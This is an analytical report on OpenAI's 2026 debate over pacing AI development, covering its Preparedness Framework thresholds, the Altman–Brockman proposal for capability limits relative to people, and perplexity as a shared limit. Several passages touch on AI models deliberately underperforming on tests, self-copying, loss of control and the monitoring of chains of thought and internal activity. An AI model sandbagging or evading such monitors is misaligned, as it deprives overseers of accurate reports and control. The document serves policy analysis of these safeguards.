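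Restricting one model also does not necessarily reduce total training by much. OpenAI's use of computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply during the July pause. But in the week after it imposed extra restrictions on Astra on 7 August, the amount going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power barred from one use moves to another, and said that discussions about pacing should take this into account.

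### Asking for brakes while accelerating

The simplest charge against OpenAI is that it was itself doing the work it asked the world to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, pointed out that the company published its acceleration figures the same weekend its chief scientist called for a slowdown. Two days after the essay, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, promoted Astra in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), calling it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and listing cybersecurity among its strengths. ABC News noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models within days of calling for pacing.

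The releases are weak evidence, because OpenAI could release a model it had already built while training the next one more slowly. The explanation of OpenAI's research by Pachocki, its chief scientist, is stronger evidence. He wrote that the company was directing its work toward recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doubted that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research.

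OpenAI's first answer is that alignment research needs capable AI, and its history partly supports this. Pachocki pointed out that researchers could monitor chains of thought only once they had built models that reason in words. Training models on human feedback, the method behind the early AI assistants, also developed alongside more general progress. But Pachocki reported in the same essay that further progress was making chains of thought less reliable to monitor.

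The argument also justifies using AI for alignment research more than using it to make AI more powerful. OpenAI's figures divide the agents' work by stage, such as writing code or analysing results, and do not show how much of it went to alignment. Some evidence from the summer is in the company's favour. It moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, and most of the computing power it gave to Astra-class reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements.

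The second answer is that a lab that slows down alone will lose ground to others that may be less careful. This is a good reason to want rules that bind everyone, but a less convincing reason for OpenAI to keep going at full speed, because Altman told the Security Council that he did not believe the company was "locked in a race" that forced it into rash decisions. OpenAI's Charter also did not put staying ahead above everything else. The summer's experience suggests that OpenAI can manage short pauses. It said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, yet it still met its September target for an automated intern. A slowdown of a year or more would be different, and OpenAI has not tried one.

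A related suspicion is that OpenAI's policy papers serve its business. Constantin reported that sceptics doubted whether the industry's motives were purely altruistic, and OpenAI's plans give them reasons for doubt. A "personal AGI" for everyone would give OpenAI a customer in every household. Pachocki made defensive systems a primary focus of the company's deployments, so OpenAI's best argument for training stronger models is also an argument for one of its products. Shared safety standards could burden smaller competitors, as Bryson had warned in 2023, although Altman told the UN that the standards should not protect the lead of companies already ahead.

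A proposal can be right even if OpenAI would profit from it, and some of what the company asked for would cost it money. Mandatory safety standards for continued training would apply first to the few companies with the largest models, including OpenAI. The company also wanted to be legally required to report publicly on its progress toward recursive self-improvement, and it published the figures showing how easily its own computing power was redirected around a restriction. Altman was less willing to let a government have the final say. Months earlier, he had reportedly urged Congress to reject mandatory federal approval before release, and in both of that year's pauses OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

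## What OpenAI now means by a threshold

OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume training in 2026 because it was applying its own thresholds. They come from its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy it first published in December 2023. The framework lists the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and what the company must do when a model has them. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, appears to still be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it judged its Astra model by the framework's definitions.

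### High and Critical

The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In each, OpenAI defines a High level, at which a model would make known routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical level, at which it would open up new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for that level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company also studies some less understood risks, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests.

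The self-improvement category bears most directly on superintelligence. OpenAI would rate a model High if it helped the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It would rate a model Critical if the model could do AI research without people. The signs would be an agent better than human research scientists, or new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would probably cross the Critical threshold, the highest in its policy.

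In practice, OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability set conditions for continuing with Astra but did not stop the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical cyber model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this definition, so it tightened security, paused any work on the model that did not yet meet the new standard, and monitored all use of Astra as an agent. A month later, it was promoting Astra to customers.

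*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company may also loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause makes some sense for release, because withholding an ability protects fewer people once anyone can get it elsewhere, but it makes less sense for development, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own model easier to control.

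OpenAI has also changed which abilities it tracks. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a threshold should cover the ability to manipulate what people believe. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in 2025, and Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading or excluding key risks. The subject returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The company wrote that document to show how it complies with Californian and European rules.

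### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed thresholds for the whole industry. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They based both positions on the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future.

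Altman and Brockman wrote that the limits should evolve and that a lab should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Altman added on X that limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases "and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The two argued that rules must be shared so that cautious labs do not fall behind, and cited the competitive disadvantage caused by OpenAI's September pause (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

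The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or how well people can still see what a model is doing and why. OpenAI may already be close to that threshold. Pachocki had written in September that the company could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. OpenAI was also building monitors that do not depend on written reasoning. In August it described detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. It said monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Altman and Brockman did not specify how well such a system would have to work before a lab could proceed.

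They also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to labs that broke it. As Constantin reported, they left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the whole proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

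Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, since no lab can break a limit that has no number. But a limit that can rise still constrains a lab if the lab has to prove something before the limit goes up. The word "relative" is a bigger problem. If people become more capable mainly because they use AI, and that counts as growth in human capabilities, each better model would help raise the limit for the next one. Altman and Brockman would need to say whether they mean the capabilities of people with AI or without it.

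### Perplexity

Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed that labs could base such limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He argued that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. Progress at prediction should therefore be a good guide to progress in AI. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

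A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next. In the example used by Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model reads "I really like" and assigns some probability to "chocolate". To score a model, a developer runs it on N tokens of text that it did not see in training. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position i, the loss L is the average of −ln pᵢ:

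L = −(1/N)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is eᴸ, where L is the loss. OpenAI uses the natural logarithm, so the "log-perplexity" it publishes is the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The perplexity of GPT-3.5 was therefore e⁰·⁹⁹ ≈ 2.69, and that of the later model was e⁰·⁷⁶ ≈ 2.14. On average, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.69 equally likely tokens. The typical probability it gave to the correct token (the geometric mean, 1/2.69) was 37%, compared with 47% for the later model. In terms of compression, the text would shrink to about 1.43 bits per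 token with GPT-3.5 and 1.10 with the later model.

These differences look small for such a large change in ability, and the scale can't be used to predict which skills will appear at which score. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the sequence so far as fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70.

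Models could get there soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and seven times as fast after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate. At the newer rate it would take less than five months, less time than OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 before release.

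### How well loss works as a limit

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which labs would promise not to cross until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. Labs would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. He did not say what the first limit should be. He acknowledged that publishing the scores would help OpenAI's competitors, and that letting a model reason in words does not lower its perplexity.

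In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for the data and thought perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, but he saw two obvious problems. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses "at least half the picture". It also depends on choices that differ between labs, including the test data and how a model divides text into tokens.

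Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 900. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Labs could remove this difference by averaging over characters instead. The test data are harder to standardise. OpenAI used code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, and rivals cannot run their models on that code unless OpenAI shares it. They could then train on it, and it would no longer be unseen text. A neutral body could keep a secret test and run every lab's models on it, but someone would have to set up that body.

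Some of the acceleration may also come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admitted it had used little held-out data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) traced the curve from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, and was significantly more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explained that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data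 and in different units, so readers can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights.

Kaplan's main objection was that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduced his figures for several OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index used by Anthropic:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
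| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A 2024 agreement among labs never to go below a loss of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warned that labs could shift the number by changing their training or the format of the test, and that a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. OpenAI's experience supports this last point. When it restricted Astra in August, most of the computing power moved to other models, and Pachocki had blamed hard training on very difficult objectives for distorting a model's good intentions.

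In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how fast AI would still progress under a cap on perplexity. He looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave the same way, which Ivanov was unsure of, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because labs would work harder on everything the cap left out.

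Halving the speed would still be a considerable slowdown, and there is another reason to watch loss. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. If so, a limit on loss would help keep models monitorable, which is what Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on. But the link is indirect, and changes in a model's design can weaken it. Labs could instead directly measure how much a model can do without visible reasoning.

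Kaplan preferred to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers that worry both companies. But they are harder to reduce to one agreed number, and perplexity's main advantage is that it provides one.

Loss does have a clear advantage over computing power, the measure OpenAI suggested in 2023. Altman had told the Senate that a limit on computing power would have to fall as methods improved, but loss already reflects improvements in pretraining. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

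### The thresholds of 2023 and 2026

The proposals of May 2023 and November 2026 both use the word threshold, but they give it different jobs.

| | May 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Capability, or a stand-in such as computing power | Capability relative to people, with perplexity as a shared measure |
| Who checks | An international authority | Altman and Brockman name no one; Pachocki suggests the labs check each other |
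| What crossing it involves | Inspections, audits, safety tests and possible limits on release | Proof of sufficient safeguards before going further |
| Does the line move? | The post describes one threshold and no procedure for moving it | A series of thresholds, with limits that can rise over time |

The 2026 proposal is stricter than the 2023 one, which would have let a lab cross the threshold and face inspection afterwards. A lab now has to prove its safeguards before it crosses, so a lab that cannot should stop. The new rule also fits Altman's view of progress as one smooth curve, because labs would stop to check at several points along it.

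The 2023 proposal was stronger on enforcement because it relied on an outside authority, while under the 2026 position a lab might judge its own proof. Rival labs have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in lenient limits, and none of them can shut down another's data centre. A government agency could, but if it also had the power to reject a lab's evidence, the lab would need its approval in advance. Altman has opposed mandatory approval before release since 2025, and he has not said whether he would accept it at these thresholds.

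Both proposals differ from a fixed prohibition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. OpenAI would allow a lab to build them once the lab had shown that its safeguards were sufficient.
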